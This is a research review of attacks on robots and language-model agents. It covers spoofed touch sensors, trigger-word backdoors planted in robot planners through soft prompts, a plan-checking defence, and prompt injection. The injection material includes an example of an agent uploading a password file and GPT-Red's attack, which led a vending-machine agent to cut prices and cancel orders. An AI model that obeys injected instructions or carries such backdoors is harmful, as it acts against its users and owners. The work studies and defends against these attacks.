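Researchers have shown that attacks can work on some robots and language-model agents. But many of the systems attacked in these tests did not learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, so the results only partly confirm the laboratory findings.

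### Misleading a robot's sense of touch

Some robot hands have magnetic touch sensors. Pressure on a soft layer moves a small magnet inside the sensor, and nearby detectors convert the change in the magnetic field into a force. To cancel interference from the Earth's magnetic field or electronic devices, the sensor can subtract neighbouring detectors' readings from one another, since a distant source affects them all about equally. A second small magnet very close to the sensor affects them unequally, so the subtraction doesn't remove its influence.

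In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness with thin magnetic tags hidden under ordinary-looking stickers. The attacker puts a tag on an object the robot will handle. The attacker must know which model of sensor the robot uses but needs no access to the robot. Some tags made the sensor report too much force, and others too little.

The first target was a robot arm that picked up a small paper box. It closed its gripper until the sensor read between 1.3 and 2 newtons, then lifted. Without a tag, it succeeded in all 20 trials. A tag that raised the reading made the arm lift too early and drop the box, while one that lowered the reading made the gripper keep closing and crush the box. The second target was a humanoid robot that should have stopped when its hand touched a vase. Under attack, it either stopped before reaching the vase or knocked it over.

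With tags that raised the reading, the attack on the arm worked more than 95% of the time when the gripper touched the box within 8 mm of the expected place. The researchers ran 20 trials at each position. They give no success rate for the humanoid.

These attacks fit the SA-MDP because the tag changes the reading but not the true force. The crushed box also shows how errors can accumulate. The gripper normally stopped closing after about 6.5 seconds, but under attack it continued until about 9 seconds. The sensor delivers 50 readings per second, so the gripper acted on about 125 extra readings, each of which let it squeeze a little harder.

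Both robots followed preset paths and compared the reported force with fixed thresholds, rather than using reinforcement learning. The tag is also a much weaker attacker than SA-RL or PA-AD, because it can't time its interference or adjust it to the robot's actions. The tests are good evidence that an outsider can falsify a real sensor's readings, as most simulated attacks assume, but they don't show how a learned policy would respond.

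Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic interference to make a touch sensor report more than nine times the true force and to shift the force's apparent direction by 65 degrees. The false readings disrupted neural networks that classify what a robot is touching, but these classification errors don't show how the damage would build up over an episode.

Researchers would have to run a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a physical robot, and falsify its readings by amounts a real attacker could produce, to learn whether the attacks on simulated walking robots also work on physical ones. Sensor noise and delays might make a carefully timed attack less effective, but the physical robot might be less stable than the simulated one even before an attack.

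As a defence, the PhantomTac paper proposes comparing the touch sensor's readings with other signals. If the gripper's motor is straining while the sensor reports almost no force, the robot should stop squeezing. An attacker would then have to falsify several signals consistently. The researchers have not tested this defence.

### Trigger words in robot planners

A household robot can use a language model to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. Developers often adapt a general model to this job without changing the model. They train a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that the system feeds to the model along with each request.

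*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in a robot planner through its soft prompt alone. The attacker needs to supply the training examples or control the tuning, but doesn't need access to the main model or the robot. When a request contains one of several trigger words, the planner adds harmful actions to its plan.

The researchers tested seven language models with two triggers each. The attack succeeded on 97.3% to 100% of requests that contained a trigger, while at least 99.4% of plans for ordinary requests were harmless. Using many triggers made the backdoor harder to hide. With ten triggers chosen by hand, other words set off the harmful behaviour up to 71.6% of the time. Choosing the triggers by optimisation reduced this to 2.5%.

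The backdoor would also be hard to notice from average performance. In a household simulator, one model's plans achieved their goals 68.8% of the time without the backdoor and 70.7% with it. Results on individual tasks varied much more. One model's success rate at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, so a developer who checked each task separately might have noticed.

Al Nahian and colleagues also had a real robot arm carry out one harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand. This shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but not how often it would succeed.

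The attack trains the soft prompt on example plans and doesn't use reinforcement learning. The planner writes its whole list before the robot moves, so the trigger causes one bad output that already contains the whole harmful sequence. In the BAFFLE tests, the trigger instead caused a series of wrong actions that carried the agent off course.

### Checking a plan before the robot acts

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence in which a second language model judges a robot's plan. Judging the plan is difficult when the harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it, with many unrelated actions in between.

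PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. It then checks one action at a time while keeping a record of what has happened to each object. The researchers compared it with a judge that sees the full plan and room description at once. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged:

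| Judge model | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% / 94.0% | 80.7% / 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% / 85.5% | 75.4% / 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% / 95.5% | 68.9% / 94.6% |

PROTEA made these three judges worse, mainly because harmless actions, such as a robot approaching a rubbish bin, can look suspicious on their own. It helped weaker judges, which missed many harmful plans when they saw everything at once. Phi-4, for example, caught only 50.7% of harmful plans that way.

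False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where harmful plans should be much rarer than in the test set. The researchers themselves also inserted the harmful actions into the test plans, so the results don't show how well PROTEA would detect harmful plans from a planner with a MuTRAP backdoor.

### Text as an observation

A language-model agent works in a loop, much like a game-playing agent. It receives a request, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and chooses its next action. The text the tool returns is an observation, and an outsider may have written part of it, since anyone can publish a web page or send an email that an agent will later read.

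In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. For example, an agent looking up a company's accounts might upload a password file because a search result contained instructions to do so.

Prompt injection differs from the usual attack on observations in three ways. The attacker can write anything that fits in the available space, rather than being limited to changes within a small radius ε. The text also stays in the agent's working context, so one altered observation can influence many later actions. Finally, the observation may be accurate, since the web page does contain the attacker's words. In this respect, the attack resembles the contorted opponent that made the simulated runner fall over, because the attacker uses an ordinary action, such as posting a comment, to create an observation that the victim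 handles badly.

### GPT-Red: training attackers and defenders together

In July 2026, OpenAI described a large attempt to train agents against this kind of attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model that looks for successful prompt injections. Each round of training has four main steps:

1. Choose a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
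2. Let the attacker try out attacks on the defender, see the results and submit a final version.
3. Reject the attack if it changes anything that a realistic outsider couldn't change. Otherwise, insert it and let the defender continue its task.
4. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, reward the defender for resisting and finishing the user's task, and update both.

The attacker can usually alter one tool result or a few unprotected files. It can't read the defender's weights, but it can sometimes see the defender's output probabilities, which makes this gray-box access.

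Early versions of GPT-Red trained against a single defender and often settled on one narrow type of attack. Training against many defenders forced it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues had suggested that KataGo would need a similar variety of attacks, but that generating them would have to take less computation. Training GPT-Red this way produced such variety, but it took a lot of computation, about as much as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

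OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. These are some of the results:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and types of task held out of training | Resisted more than 50% of attacks, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | None succeeded |
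| Attacks disguised as the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, so the last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence. Defenders trained against a learning attacker resisted held-out attacks better than defenders trained against one that didn't learn.

The human attacks are a weak test because people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks during the test, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo's defences also looked strong until Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against them. A stricter test would continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 and measure how much computation it needs to find reliable attacks.

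Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. If 4% of attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI's products have further protections that the test left out.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on getting models to answer forbidden requests. Their main measurements record whether an attack achieved its goal but not how much damage spread through the rest of a long task.

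GPT-Red was tested on one working system outside a simulator, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real agent. It also shows how one false message can cause lasting harm, since later customers would see the wrong price.

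### Why success falls exponentially

Many agents fail at long tasks even without an attacker. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% for 69 steps and halves with every additional 69. This exponential decay is in the chance of a perfect run, whereas the earlier H² result concerns the average reward lost.

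Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H that an agent can complete with probability s, if p is now its chance of getting a step right:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. An improvement that is barely visible on a short test can therefore make an agent useful for tasks ten times as long.

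Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same model to software tasks, measuring a task's length by how long it would take a person. If the error rate is constant, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had found them to be between a quarter and a sixth as long, so success fell more gradually with length than the model predicts.

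One possible explanation is that agents make fewer errors as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It fails 37% of all tasks within the first 10 steps, but only 25% of the remaining ones within the next 10. The agent seems to become more reliable only because most of the remaining tasks are easy.

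Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In each of four experiments with two reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. A developer who measures the error rate on short tasks may therefore underestimate it on long ones, even before mistakes compound.

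### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To measure directly how errors compound, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a task that required no planning. At each turn, the model looked up a word's value in a list and added it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

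The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as this share rose, even though the history stayed the same length. Very large models handled long, correct histories almost perfectly but did worse when the histories contained errors. This is strong evidence that a mistake can make later mistakes more likely, and an attacker who can alter an agent's history might exploit this effect.

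Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, though the researchers also found the effect in more realistic agent tests.

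An error can also persist without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process a series of records and keep count of them. About 100 steps in, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the later counts stayed 10 too high, just as a deviation in the system x′ = ax + d stays constant when a = 1 and there is no further disturbance.

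When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. In another test, the count went wrong in every run with irrelevant text before each record and in none without it. An attacker might therefore disrupt such an agent without false information or instructions. The experiment used one small model without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may be less fragile.

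Agents in more open-ended tasks seem to recover best when they receive a clear sign that they have failed. *ASIWorld* (2026) found that most agents in a survival game eventually recovered from explicit errors but could lose track of details when no error message appeared. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong ID can affect an agent's later work and produce results that are consistent with each other but wrong. The effects of an attack that produces no visible error could persist in the same way.

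### How error correction changes the curve

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reduced the error rate by voting on every step. Their system, MAKER, solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that required more than a million moves. It used separate calls to a language model for each move and gave the model only the information needed for that move. It kept sampling answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes.

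If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the vote picks the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, the chance of completing a task without an error is:

| Required lead k | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | Almost 0 |
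| 3 | 99.99% | 99% | 36% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 99.99% | 99% |

The chance of success still falls exponentially as the task gets longer, but each extra vote in the required lead lets the method handle tasks about 100 times longer. Keeping the calls separate also keeps a long history of the model's own errors out of its input. The method requires a task that someone can divide into small steps whose answers can be compared.

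Voting fails if the model is usually wrong on a particular step. If the right answer comes up only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of choosing it to 16%. *LEAD* (2026) identifies this as a bottleneck, because one such step can ruin a task even if the model handles all the others well.

An attacker can cause the same problem on purpose by altering a web page that every call reads. The calls may then all make the same mistake, and more votes will only make the wrong answer more certain. Voting therefore protects well against random errors but poorly against false information that all the calls share. Checking a second, independent source would help more, as the motor signals might for the robot gripper and the reminders did for the counter.

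### The record of attacks on deployed agents

The robot attacks above were all laboratory tests, and OpenAI attacked the vending machine in its own office. Outsiders have exploited at least one kind of publicly available agent. Go players copied the cyclic attack, but the only harm was that the programs lost some games. Wallace and colleagues mention that developers also train language models on real attacks from production systems, but don't say how many such attacks there were or how much damage they did.

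None of these works documents a malicious outsider causing serious harm by attacking a deployed agent trained by reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence that deployed agents are safe, because attackers may have had little reason to try, especially where easier methods such as stealing a password would work. Victims may also fail to recognise an attack. A dropped box looks like an ordinary malfunction, and when an agent follows an attacker's instructions on a web page, its log may look like normal work. Companies may also not disclose the incidents they discover.

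Suppose victims detect and report one successful attack in ten. After ten successful attacks, there is a 35% chance that none has been reported. If investigators could confirm that 100 independent, serious attempts had all failed, they could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 3%. Estimating the risk therefore requires a count of failed attempts as well as successful ones.
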